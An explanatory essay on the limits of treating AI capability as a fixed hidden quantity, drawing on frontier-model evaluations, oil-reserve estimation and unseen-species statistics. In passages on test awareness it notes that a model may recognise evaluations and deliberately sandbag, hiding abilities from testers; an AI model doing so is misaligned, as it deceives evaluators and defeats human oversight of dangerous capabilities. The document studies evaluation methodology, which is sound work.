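# The limits of treating AI capability as a fixed hidden quantity

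## What it means to treat AI capability as a stock

An AI system's capability is what it can do at a stated level of success under stated conditions. Companies that build AI systems, and some governments, test new systems before release, especially for capabilities that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Evaluators often speak as if each system held a fixed, partly hidden stock of capability that good enough testing would bring up, much as drilling brings up oil. This picture is convenient and may be partly right, but it rests on assumptions that could be false.

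In July 2026, OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.6, a family of three models of which Sol is the most capable. The top danger level in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, is called Critical. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. To test whether Sol could do this, OpenAI gave it the source code of widely used, well-defended programs, including web browsers, along with a large amount of computation and software that kept many lines of investigation going in parallel, sometimes for days. Sol found credible flaws in how the programs handle memory and turned some of them into building blocks for an attack, but it never completed an attack.

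In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company reported that Sol had produced no working exploit of critical severity "in standard configurations", and it placed Sol below Critical. It extended the ruling to Terra and Luna because they are smaller and did worse on stand-in tests such as hacking puzzles. (OpenAI was applying the framework then in force. By August it was rewriting the document, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported.)

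The test result concerns Sol in certain configurations. The ruling concerns Sol.

### Models and the conditions of use

A language model such as Sol is a large mathematical function that takes in text and computes what should come next. Its weights are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that determine how the function behaves. Training adjusts the weights using a huge body of data. When training ends, the developer can copy the weights to any number of machines, so every user of that version gets the same ones. It feels natural to think of capability as something inside the model, probably because the weights are a fixed object inside it.

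But the weights do nothing without a prompt, the text that sets the model its task, and inference compute, the computation the model uses while working. People often count this compute in tokens, the pieces of text the model reads and writes. Current models can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and a user can pay for more or less of it. The amount matters enough that OpenAI reports many of GPT-5.6's results as curves across levels of effort instead of single scores.

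For longer jobs, developers put the model inside a scaffold, or harness, which is software that gives it tools, manages its memory and runs it in repeated steps. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) describes the scaffold as standing between the model and the outside environment and structuring the model's reasoning and planning. Researchers often assess safety by putting questions to a bare model, then apply the findings to the scaffolded agent. The paper calls it a strong and unsubstantiated assumption that the findings still hold, since the agent's inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing can all differ from those of the bare model.

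Fine-tuning goes further than any of this because it changes the weights themselves. It is additional training, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. Treating capability as a stock gives no ready answer to whether a fine-tuned model is still the model that the evaluators tested.

A dangerous-capability evaluation combines these pieces. For one developer, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the environment, the tools and harness, the use of "helpful-only" versions of the model (which do not refuse dangerous requests), the human and AI results used for comparison, and the scores that would rule a danger in or out. A simple example is OpenAI's virology test, which has 350 questions about laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile,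 and Sol scored 55.5%.

### Why a failed test gives only a lower bound

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the usual methods: prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of many attempts, adding a scaffold, or having several copies of the model criticise one another. Testers have limited time and ideas, so they try only some of these.

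A little notation helps here. Let *p*(*m*, *c*) be the true success rate of model *m* on a task under conditions *c*, where *c* covers the prompt, the scaffold, the tools and the compute budget. Testers try a set of conditions *T* and keep the best result. Other people can reach a wider set *F*, which includes everything in *T*. Then

max *p*(*m*, *c*) over *T* ≤ max *p*(*m*, *c*) over *F*.

Measured performance is a lower bound on the best achievable performance, which may be much higher. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance a test drew out and what a better-resourced effort would draw out. Success on a task shows that the model can do it, but failure leaves open whether the model could succeed with better elicitation.

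*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's best performance, so no amount of current testing can establish an upper bound on its capability. More training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model could turn a failure into a success. The model might also learn a missing skill from material in its prompt, so even failing every component of a task would not prove that it cannot do the task. The paper also cautions against generalizing too far from successes. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but its score may not carry over to real attacks, which are not drawn from that set.

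We can still learn from a failed test, and we learn more the harder and more cleverly the testers tried. OpenAI's testers tried fairly hard. Barnett and Thiergart themselves accept that evaluations could in principle assess misuse of an existing model, if evaluators are better than attackers at drawing out dangerous performance. Evaluators may have an advantage, such as access to fine-tuning or to versions without safety training, but they lose much of it if the weights leak or the developer publishes them.

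A failed test can support a claim of safety only with an added assumption about what other people will manage to do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic claims about AI, takes the strict position that a capability claim that doesn't describe the elicitation used is really a claim about a testing configuration.

### The four assumptions

The stock picture supplies the missing premise cheaply. It consists of four assumptions:

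1. The amount of capability does not depend on conditions.
2. Combining parts creates nothing new.
3. The thing measured does not react to the measurement.
4. The amount stays the same after release.

If the amount does not depend on conditions, then "in standard configurations" is a harmless detail, and Sol's failure in one good set-up stands for its failure in all of them. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for human examinations, has an exact version of this idea:

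*φ*<sub>ij</sub> = *θ*<sub>i</sub> + *ε*<sub>ij</sub>

Here *φ* is the score of model *i* on item *j*, *θ* is the model's ability and *ε* is random error. Average enough scores and the error washes out, leaving *θ*. *Position* (2025), a paper which argues that evaluators should state the theory of capability they rely on, adds a term for systematic shifts that come from the wording or structure of the input:

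*φ*<sub>ij</sub> = *θ*<sub>i</sub> + *s*(*x*<sub>ij</sub>) + *ε*<sub>ij</sub>

The average now mixes ability with the effect of the wording, and we cannot separate them from the data without a further assumption, such as that the shifts cancel out over the natural variety of wordings. One could add a similar term for the scaffold or the compute budget, but it is harder to see why those shifts would cancel, since an attacker will pick a good scaffold.

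The assumption about combination matters because attackers can pair a model such as Sol with a specialised bug-finding program, a second model or a human expert. Testing each part is enough if combining them creates nothing new. Otherwise, a system may improve with no change in the underlying model (a non-model gain), and testing the model by itself will not detect the improvement.

Unlike oil, which does not respond to the drill, a model reads the test and may pick up signs that it is being tested. It might then sandbag, or deliberately underperform, which would make a low score compatible with almost any level of capability.

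OpenAI ruled on Sol in July, but people go on using a model for months or years, and in that time they build scaffolds, trade prompts and, where they can, fine-tune it. In the notation above, *F* grows after release while *T* stays the same. Even Barnett and Thiergart partly keep the idea of fixed capability. They write that systems able to learn new capabilities autonomously "should no longer be thought of as having a fixed capability profile", which suggests that today's systems may be thought of as having one.

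OpenAI asserts none of the four assumptions, and its effort curves are hard to reconcile with the first. Its ruling doesn't strictly need them either. It would be enough that the testers' conditions were at least as favourable as any that attackers will reach while the ruling stands. That may well be true of Sol, but it is a claim about attackers, tools and the passage of time, and it needs its own evidence. Treating capability as a stock risks making that evidence look unnecessary.

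### Where the picture is at work

Treating capability as a stock matters most in developers' safety policies. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve companies' policies against the rule that if an indicator of risk crosses a threshold, safeguards must reach a matching level. Companies often define these thresholds by capability. If a model stays below one, its developer can argue that the model is safe because it lacks the dangerous capability, which safety researchers call an inability argument. California now requires large developers to publish their policies, and a company that violates its own can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

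Stelling and colleagues also note that better scaffolding in the outside world may call for new safeguards "even if model capabilities remain constant". This is good advice, but the wording implies that a better scaffold changes only the model's surroundings and not its capability. Under the conditional definition, the system can now do more.

Google DeepMind has issued a verdict in the same form as OpenAI's. It found that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked dangerous capabilities relating to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects to this finding, saying that for biological threats, DeepMind shared results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human performance or stating what would have changed its mind.

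A more recent example, and perhaps the clearest, is OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In a view he calls simplified, developers first pretrain a model on a very large dataset, which creates latent capabilities, and then elicit them with prompting, fine-tuning and other methods. He proposes tracking the first step with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token. Its logarithm is the average negative log probability the model gives to each actual next token in a text it has not trained on, so lower is better. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to pass certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could better understand and monitor their models. Another OpenAI text from that month, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls perplexity "our closest approximation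 of model IQ".

Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity at all. That is a large exception for a measure of general intelligence, so two systems with the same perplexity may differ widely in what they can do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, endorsed perplexity more modestly, as a good candidate for one tracking measure among others.

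The picture also appears in ordinary vocabulary. AISI writes of "hidden capabilities" and a model's "full potential", and Barnett and Thiergart write of a system's "true capabilities". Such words are sometimes shorthand and sometimes technical terms. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) defines a capability as a latent, monotonic property that explains and predicts success across tasks. "Monotonic" means roughly that more of the property never makes success less likely. "Latent" means that researchers infer the property from a pattern of scores, and it can be useful for prediction without being a fixed amount of anything.

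Treating capability as a stock is attractive because it simplifies decisions. A release decision is a yes or a no on a particular date, and an evaluator can make it by comparing one number with one threshold. Without the stock picture, the evaluator has something more like a table, with a row for each combination of scaffold, budget and user, and the table gets longer every month. OpenAI also saved itself work by drawing conclusions about Terra and Luna from Sol, which makes sense if the three models have different amounts of the same capability. Developers who want to slow down together also need a measure they can compare across companies.

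Thresholds can still be used without treating capability as a stock, though they become less simple. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, imagines a gate, the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, and a ladder, the resources and expertise that actor can use to reach it. The same model may then make the harm feasible for one group but not another. Anthropic seems to have loosened its own thresholds. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of part of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that its February 2026 policy puts less emphasis on binary rule-in and rule-out tests and more on overall assessments of risk.

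### Existing models and later ones

People often confuse how much an existing model can do with how fast later models will improve. Barnett and Thiergart separate the two questions by pointing out that evaluators can interact with an existing model but can only infer what a future one will do.

On 1 September 2026, less than two months after the July ruling on Sol, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a newer model, Astra, had met the Critical threshold "with the right tools and access". Astra is a different model, so its result doesn't refute the ruling. A Critical result from Sol would count against the ruling, and that could happen without any new model.

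AISI suggests that elicitation experiments could serve as a cheap proxy for where models are heading, because a later model may easily do what today's model can do only with a clever scaffold. This may be a good rule of thumb, but it is a hypothesis about how models develop, and measuring today's model cannot establish it. Several developers rely on a similar hypothesis in their policies when they treat the absence of warning signs in a current model as a reason to think the next, somewhat larger one will be safe. Barnett and Thiergart reply that the warning signs and the danger might appear at the same time.

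Trend lines need particular care. If a laboratory tests each new model with a better scaffold than it used for the last, the rise in scores comes partly from the models and partly from the scaffolds. Someone has to run the old models in the new scaffold to find out how much each contributed.

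## How other fields estimate hidden stocks, and what their methods assume

Geologists estimate how much oil lies under undrilled seabed, and ecologists estimate how many species live in a forest from the ones they have caught. Both have spent decades checking such estimates against later discoveries. Their methods can work well, but only under certain conditions, and each of the four assumptions in the stock picture matches one of them.

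### Oil resources and reserves

In 1972 Vincent McKelvey, the director of the US Geological Survey, published a diagram that sorts mineral deposits by how sure geologists are that they exist and by whether extracting them would be profitable. Resources include all of these deposits, even those that nobody has found or that are too costly to extract. Reserves are only the known deposits that companies can profitably extract at a given price with given techniques. A rise in price can therefore increase reserves even if nobody finds a new deposit.

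Norway keeps accounts along these lines. The Norwegian Offshore Directorate (the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, or NPD, until 2024) separates reserves from contingent resources, which are discoveries that companies have not yet committed to develop. It also estimates undiscovered resources, which Offshore Energy's *NPD boosts Norwegian total petroleum resource base* describes as oil and gas that probably exists but that no well has proven. The Directorate's *Resource Accounts 2024* reports that reserves rose and contingent resources fell, as one would expect when companies decide to develop earlier discoveries.

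Reserves can also grow for reasons that have little to do with geology. In 2005 the directorate set a target of adding 800 million cubic metres of oil to reserves within ten years, and Norway fell short. According to Offshore Engineer's *More to play for on NCS*, it would have met the target if companies had submitted the development plan for one field, Johan Sverdrup, before the end of 2014. Offshore Engineer's *Norway ‘not halfway done’ with new oil, gas discoveries* reported that the directorate later estimated that better recovery methods could yield another 850 million cubic metres if companies invested in projects they had already identified. Some oil also sits in tight rock, and the trade magazine Offshore reported that companies will need new technology and lower costs to produce much of it.

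The economist Erich Zimmermann argued in 1933 that a substance in the ground becomes a resource only when people want it and know how to get it. Morris Adelman, an economist at MIT, argued that the total amount of oil in the ground is unknown, probably unknowable and of no economic interest, because companies will stop extracting oil when it costs too much, long before it runs out. In his view, reserves are like goods in a warehouse, which companies restock by investing.

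The Norwegian seabed holds a definite number of barrels of oil, but nobody can say how many are obtainable without stating a price and a technique. Resource estimators who use McKelvey's distinction have therefore long avoided assuming that the obtainable amount is independent of conditions. A model's weights are fixed as the rock is fixed, while what people can do with the model is more like the obtainable reserves.

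### How good the oil estimates were

Companies estimate the size of a prospect, a place where they think oil or gas has collected, before they drill it. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Exploration look-back analyses* compared these estimates with what the wells found. In applications for the eighth to fourteenth licensing rounds, companies overestimated the size of discoveries by an average factor of 2.2, and the true size fell inside their stated range in only two out of ten cases.

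Companies may exaggerate in an application to win a licence, so the agency also looked at estimates for wells that companies went on to drill. The average overestimate was a factor of 2.5 for 195 exploration wells from 1990 to 1997, and the same for wells from 1998 to 2007. For 2007 to 2016, it was 1.4 for oil and 2.1 for gas. The companies' ranges ran from a figure they gave a 90% chance of being exceeded (P90) to one they gave a 10% chance (P10), so about 80% of the results should have fallen inside. About 58% of the oil discoveries and 47% of the gas discoveries did, and most of the others fell below the range.

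The figure of 1.4 may reflect real improvement, but the agency had switched from counting wells to counting drilling targets and warns against a direct comparison. It also left out surprise finds, which companies had not forecast, so the figure omits some cases where companies expected too little. Still, it is hard to dispute that companies tended to forecast too much. GEO ExPro's *Using AI to Estimate Hydrocarbon Prospect Size* reports that only two of 33 comparable wells from 2015 to 2017 found more than the companies had projected. In *A review of exploration activity and results from 2015 to 2017*, the agency's statistician, Veding, called the forecasts consistent and very optimistic.

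GEO ExPro also criticises the US Geological Survey because the volumes in all but one of about 20 basins came in far below its P10 estimate. This criticism is weaker than it sounds, because P10 is the high estimate, and even with good forecasts the volumes would fall below it in about 18 of 20 basins.

Estimates for the whole Norwegian shelf, by contrast, were too low. World Oil's *Norwegian Petroleum Directorate releases 2017 resource report* gives an increase of more than 40% in estimated total resources since 1990, and by 2017 companies had already proven more than the agency's entire 1990 estimate. Companies tend to drill the prospects with the highest estimates, which are disproportionately the ones somebody overestimated, but the national total also depends on areas and techniques that nobody had tried in 1990. An evaluator can't borrow a simple correction from oil, such as "the truth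 is usually lower", because the direction of the error depended on what people were estimating.

### Species that nobody has caught

Statisticians have studied a simpler version of the problem. Suppose a tester samples *n* successes from a model and sorts them into types. I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that Φ<sub>1</sub>/*n* estimates the probability that the next success will be of a type not yet seen, where Φ<sub>1</sub> is the number of types that appeared exactly once. If ten types appeared once in a sample of 200, the estimated chance that the next success will be of a new type is 5%.

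To see why, take one of the *n* observations out of the sample at random. Its type is missing from the remaining *n* − 1 observations only if it appeared exactly once, and the chance of picking such an observation is Φ<sub>1</sub>/*n*. More formally, let *p*<sub>x</sub> be the probability of drawing type *x*. After *n* independent draws, the expected probability of all the unseen types together is

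Σ *p*<sub>x</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>x</sub>)<sup>*n*</sup>,

while the expected value of the estimate is

Σ *p*<sub>x</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>x</sub>)<sup>*n*−1</sup>.

The two differ by a single draw. Lee and Böhme (2024) note in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* that the resulting bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*.

The estimate also comes with a guarantee. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), which uses it to study facts that are rare in training data, gives an error bound of

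1/*n* + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/*n*),

which holds with probability at least 1 − γ. With 10,000 draws and 95% confidence, that is about five percentage points. This is useful for forecasting ordinary behaviour but no help with a danger that appears once in 10,000 attempts. Nor does the estimate give the number of unseen types, since a 1% chance of something new could come from one type or from a thousand.

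Predicting how many new types will turn up requires a further step. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu, 2016) reproduces his table, which starts with 118 species caught once, 74 caught twice and 44 caught three times. Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years.

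Good and George Toulmin later gave a general answer. Suppose that Corbet catches a species λ times on average in the first period, with random (Poisson) variation, and that the second period is *t* times as long. The probability that he misses the species in the first period and catches it in the second is

e<sup>−λ</sup>(1 − e<sup>−*t*λ</sup>) = e<sup>−λ</sup>(*t*λ − (*t*λ)²/2! + (*t*λ)³/3! − …).

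The probability that he catches it exactly *i* times in the first period is e<sup>−λ</sup>λ<sup>*i*</sup>/*i*!. Add up the terms over all species, and the unknown values of λ disappear. What remains is a prediction that uses only the observed counts, where Φ<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of species that he caught *i* times:

*U* = *t*Φ<sub>1</sub> − *t*²Φ<sub>2</sub> + *t*³Φ<sub>3</sub> − …

For a second period of equal length, *t* = 1, and Corbet's table gives

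118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + 29 − 22 + 20 − 19 + 20 − 15 + 12 − 14 + 6 − 12 + 6 = 75.

So Corbet could expect about 75 new species. This is a remarkable result, because it says something definite about butterflies that nobody had seen.

The formula also quickly becomes unreliable over longer periods. If Corbet had planned to stay for four more years, *t* would be 2 and each count would be multiplied by a power of two. The formula would then predict 8,388 new species from the same 15 counts, or minus 188,220 without the last count. Statisticians can stabilize it by shrinking the later terms. But Orlitsky and colleagues proved that, without extra assumptions, no method can reliably predict much further than about log *n* times the original sample size *n*, so squaring the sample size only doubles that multiple.

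To go further, statisticians have to assume something about how rare the rare species are, for example that their frequencies follow a power law. Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet (2022), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems*, recommend building such knowledge into the model where it exists. All these methods also assume that the new samples come from the same population as the old ones.

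Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, warns against confusing how much we will discover with how much we could discover. For example, the number of software bugs that users will run into next year is different from the number that exist. Corbet's data show the difference. Anne Chao's estimator puts the number of species he missed at a minimum of Φ<sub>1</sub>²/(2Φ<sub>2</sub>), which is 118²/(2 × 74), or about 94. There is no maximum, because any number of extremely rare species could exist without appearing in the table. A safety evaluator would need a maximum to rule out a dangerous capability.

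Eriksson also describes a case in which prediction is hopeless, where all the animals live in one cave and an expedition finds either all of them or none. A new scaffold that suddenly makes a whole group of tasks feasible would create the same problem.

### Two test teams and the conditions they break

Ecologists who want to count animals often catch some, mark them, release them and then catch a second batch. Suppose they mark *n*<sub>1</sub> animals the first time and catch *n*<sub>2</sub> the second time, of which *m* carry marks. If the second catch is a fair sample, the marked share of the catch should match the marked share of the whole population *N*. Then *m*/*n*<sub>2</sub> = *n*<sub>1</sub>/*N*, which gives the capture-recapture estimate

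*N* = *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*.

Suppose two teams test the same model separately. One finds 40 dangerous abilities and the other finds 50, with 20 in common. The estimated total is 40 × 50 / 20 = 100. The teams have found 70 between them, so about 30 remain undiscovered.

Suppose instead that the teams use the same prompts and the same scaffold, and have 40 abilities in common. The estimate falls to 40 × 50 / 40 = 50, which is the number they have already found, so no abilities seem to be left. But the overlap may be large only because the teams searched in the same places, not because they searched thoroughly.

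Even when teams use different methods, their estimate can be too low because some things are harder to find than others. Suppose a model has 50 easy abilities, which each team finds with probability 0.8, and 200 hard ones, which each team finds with probability 0.05. If the teams work independently, each will find about 50 abilities, and 32 or 33 of these will be the same. The resulting estimate is about 77 abilities, but the model has 250. Oil exploration has the same problem. Companies explored the most attractive Norwegian areas first and, with a few exceptions, found the largest fields early, according to Norwegian Petroleum's *Exploration activity*. The early finds were therefore a poor sample of the later ones. With a model, the chance of finding an ability depends on the prompt, the tools and the budget. The assumption that everything is equally detectable therefore plays the same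 role as the stock picture's assumption that capability does not depend on conditions.

Capture-recapture also needs a natural unit to count. A butterfly belongs to one species or another, but "writing a working exploit" could count as one ability or five, and the choice changes the estimate. The method also assumes that the units stay separate, so that combining them creates nothing new. A hundred abilities make 4,950 pairs, and if some pairs allow a user to do something that neither ability allows alone, it is unclear what the total should include.

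Animals may also learn from being trapped. One that disliked the trap will avoid it next time, which makes *m* too small and the estimate too high, while one that liked the bait will come back and make the estimate too low. The matching assumption is that the thing measured does not react to measurement. A model that recognises tests and holds back may hide the same abilities in every test from the start. Both teams would then miss those abilities, and their lists would not show it.

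Finally, the simple formula assumes a closed population, in which no animal arrives or leaves between the two catches. The stock picture similarly assumes that the amount of capability stays the same after release.

Ecologists have partly solved this last problem. In 1965 George Jolly and George Seber separately published a method for open populations, which uses at least three visits. On a middle visit the ecologist catches *n* animals, of which *m* already carry marks, and releases *R* animals with marks. Later visits turn up *r* of those *R* animals, as well as *z* animals that carried older marks but escaped capture on the middle visit. If all marked animals are equally likely to turn up again, the number of marked animals alive at the middle visit is

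*M* = *m* + *Rz*/*r*,

and the whole population is *N* = *Mn*/*m*. Suppose that *n* = 50, *m* = 20, *R* = 50, *r* = 25 and *z* = 30. Then *M* = 20 + 50 × 30/25 = 80, and *N* = 80 × 50/20 = 200. With more visits, the ecologist can also estimate how many animals survive from one visit to the next and how many join.

A test team could do something similar by retesting a released model every month. This would drop the closed-population condition but keep the others, including countable units and roughly equal detectability. The method also can't distinguish an animal that died from one that moved away for good. It estimates only past arrivals, so it can't predict what happens when someone fine-tunes the model next year.

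Capture records also cannot distinguish an animal that arrives in March from one that was there all along but impossible to catch until March. This limit matters more for AI because if nobody could get a model to do a task in January and somebody does in March, we cannot tell from such records alone whether the capability was hidden or new.

### Counting the theorems that a model knows

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied these ideas directly to language models. They asked each of nine models to name 20 mathematical theorems, encouraged it to include rare ones and repeated the request 30,000 times. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, merged different names for the same theorem and counted how often each one appeared. Then they used a smoothed version of the Good-Toulmin formula to predict how many more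 theorems would appear if they asked 100 times as many questions. Some of their results were:

| Model | Theorems named | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 |
| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 |

GPT-4o named fewer theorems than the older ChatGPT-3.5 but had a higher estimated total, because more of the theorems it named came up only rarely. Li and colleagues think this makes sense, since GPT-4o had more training data. They conclude from all their experiments that models typically express only 20% to 50% of their knowledge, although the share for theorems was above 50% in seven of the nine models.

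The basic idea has some support. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that when a model gives a wrong or unsure answer, the correct one is often among its high-probability candidates. Li and colleagues also tested their formula by hiding between half and three quarters of their data and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close.

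But those tests covered predictions up to three times the size of the sample, and the published totals extrapolate to 100 times. For 600,000 theorem names, log *n* is about 13, so a factor of 100 is far outside the range in which Orlitsky and colleagues could offer a useful guarantee. Li and colleagues chose 100 partly because the estimates stop rising at around 80. That plateau is weak evidence that the model has run out of theorems, because the smoothed formula uses a fixed number of terms whose weights settle at fixed values as *t* grows, so its estimates have to level off. With eight terms, the estimate approaches 8Φ<sub>1</sub> − 28Φ<sub>2</sub> + 56Φ<sub>3</sub> and so on, regardless of how many theorems remain unobserved.

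Some of the estimated totals are also impossible together, because a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. Li and colleagues made a second count that added laws, lemmas, conjectures and other mathematical items to the theorems. For DeepSeek-V3, they estimated 241 theorems but only 203 items of all kinds. They did the same for diseases, and for Mistral-7B they estimated 1,723 diseases of particular body parts but only 1,276 diseases altogether.

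Good-Toulmin also assumes that each observation is an independent draw, but a model that lists 20 theorems at once will usually avoid repeating itself. Eriksson makes the same point about trading cards, where treating packs as independent is more realistic than treating the cards inside them that way. The models may also have been sampled unequally. The paper's tally of common answers suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered about 5,000 requests, not 30,000.

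More importantly, the totals change with how the model is asked. Clearer instructions and longer lists raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. So did a higher temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. If the method were measuring a fixed stock, a better prompt should make theorems appear faster but leave the estimated total about the same. Li and colleagues picked the settings that gave the highest numbers, which is sensible for elicitation, but the resulting total describes a model and a prompt together.

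Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, named the Pythagorean theorem in essentially every list and produced only 100 different theorems in 30,000 attempts. It is hard to believe that it knew only 515, and a tester who asked about theorems by name would probably find many more. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2025) instead used a model's answers to generate further questions, and extracted 101 million statements about 2.9 million things from GPT-4o-mini, a small model. These statements are not theorems, and some are false, so the numbers aren't comparable. But repeating one prompt, even 30,000 times, finds only what that prompt tends to bring up.

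Li and colleagues admit that their method suits discrete items that a computer can check, and that knowing a theorem's name is not the same as understanding the theorem. They say proof techniques, for example, are much harder to count because a single proof may combine several. Dangerous capabilities look more like proof techniques than theorem names.

In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) count something closer to elicitation, the short instructions within prompts that improve a model's performance on a task, such as "no filler words". They collect these by searching the web, asking a language model and taking apart prompts from an existing optimisation program. A version of Chao's estimator then uses the number of instructions found once or twice to estimate how many are still missing. They also extend a curve of past improvements to estimate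 how much better the best prompt could be. In checks on their own data, the error was negligible up to eight instructions ahead.

This comes close to measuring one part of the elicitation gap, but Spangher and colleagues note that their estimates cover only the instructions their own collection methods would eventually find. The estimates also leave out features such as tone that don't break down into separate instructions. The researchers can't rule out a missing instruction with an unusually large effect, and their attempt to model such extremes failed. That limitation may be tolerable when the goal is to improve benchmark scores, but in a test for dangerous capabilities, the rare prompt with a very large effect matters most.

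## Conceptual analysis: what it is for a model to have a capability

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 multi-step arithmetic problems. With a prompt that asks only for the answer, the model solves 20. With a prompt that shows three worked examples and asks the model to write out its steps, it solves 80. The weights are the same both times. Can the model solve these problems?

Counting methods like those used for butterflies don't help here, because the tester first has to decide what counts as finding a capability. Researchers have understood capability in at least four ways: as reliable success on a set of inputs, a mechanism inside the model, a latent factor behind its scores, and a disposition to succeed if set to the task.

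### Reliable success on a set of inputs

On the simplest account, a model has a capability if it succeeds often enough on problems of the right kind. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items. A single failure is weak evidence that the model lacks the capability, since it might come from ambiguous wording or software that misread the answer.

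Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, turn this account into a formula. Let *Q* be a distribution of queries (the problems), *P* a distribution of prompts, and *s*(*M*; *q*, *p*) the score of model *M* on query *q* with prompt *p*. The capability is present if the average score reaches a threshold *τ*:

E<sub>*q*∼*Q*, *p*∼*P*</sub>[*s*(*M*; *q*, *p*)] ≥ *τ*.

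The result must also survive minor changes to the queries and prompts.

In the example, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. If half the prompts in *P* are short and half are long, the model's average score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. The same model has the capability if *τ* is 0.4 and lacks it if *τ* is 0.6. An evaluator who tests it only on long prompts gets 0.8 and finds the capability present at either value of *τ*.

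The evaluator chooses the queries, the prompts, the scoring rule and the threshold *τ*. The evaluator also has to decide which changes count as minor. Another decision is how far above *τ* performance must be, because Balasubramanian and colleagues write that it must be "significantly above" *τ*, but in their formula it only has to reach *τ*. The formula doesn't include tools or compute, so the evaluator sets those too, perhaps without noticing.

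Averaging a model's scores across prompts makes sense for predicting how well it will serve ordinary users, who write all sorts of prompts, but not for predicting what attackers can do with it, since they will keep using the best prompt they find.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds to sort tasks by how likely the model is to solve them within a compute budget. Success is practically impossible below the first threshold and reliable above the second. The tasks in between matter to anyone who can try repeatedly. If a model solves a problem in 1% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. Repeated attempts are therefore close to a reliable method for someone who can check the answers, as a hacker can check whether an exploit works, but they leave someone who can't check with mostly wrong answers.

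### Mechanisms and latent factors

A different approach is to identify the capability with whatever inside the model produces the success. Balasubramanian and colleagues propose that capabilities correspond to directions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. To find the direction for step-by-step reasoning, they ran the same queries through a source model with and without that reasoning and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then used a linear transformation to map the difference onto a second model and added the result to that model's activations as it ran.

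With a direction taken from Qwen1.5-14B, the smaller Qwen1.5-7B went from 8.0% to 20.1% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without further training or a prompt asking it to reason. The developer's instruction-tuned version of the smaller model scored 18.2% even with such a prompt.

This is fairly good evidence for something like hidden capability. A single direction can hardly contain the solutions to all those problems, so much of what the smaller model needed was probably already in its weights. On this account, the model in the arithmetic example could solve the problems all along, and the long prompt activated a mechanism that the short one didn't. Balasubramanian and colleagues similarly call a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it.

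But we can't infer from a mechanism alone how often the model will succeed. The steered model still failed on about four problems in five, and the researchers chose the steering strength by testing different values on a separate set of problems, which is itself a form of elicitation. Mechanisms can also interfere with one another. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) discusses a small network that had learned a general method for modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, but still did badly on new problems because answers it had memorised earlier interfered. An observer who found the general method inside the network would have overestimated its performance.

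A latent factor is a more abstract kind of hidden cause, which statisticians infer from scores alone. They could treat the long and short prompts as separate tests, average their scores, or keep the better score. The factor might then predict quite well which models will do best on similar problems, but someone still has to specify which prompt the prediction is for.

### Competence and performance

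Perhaps the long prompt only removes an obstacle. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what a speaker knows, from performance, how they use that knowledge on a given occasion. People who know the grammar still lose track of sentences with many nested clauses because they can't hold enough in memory.

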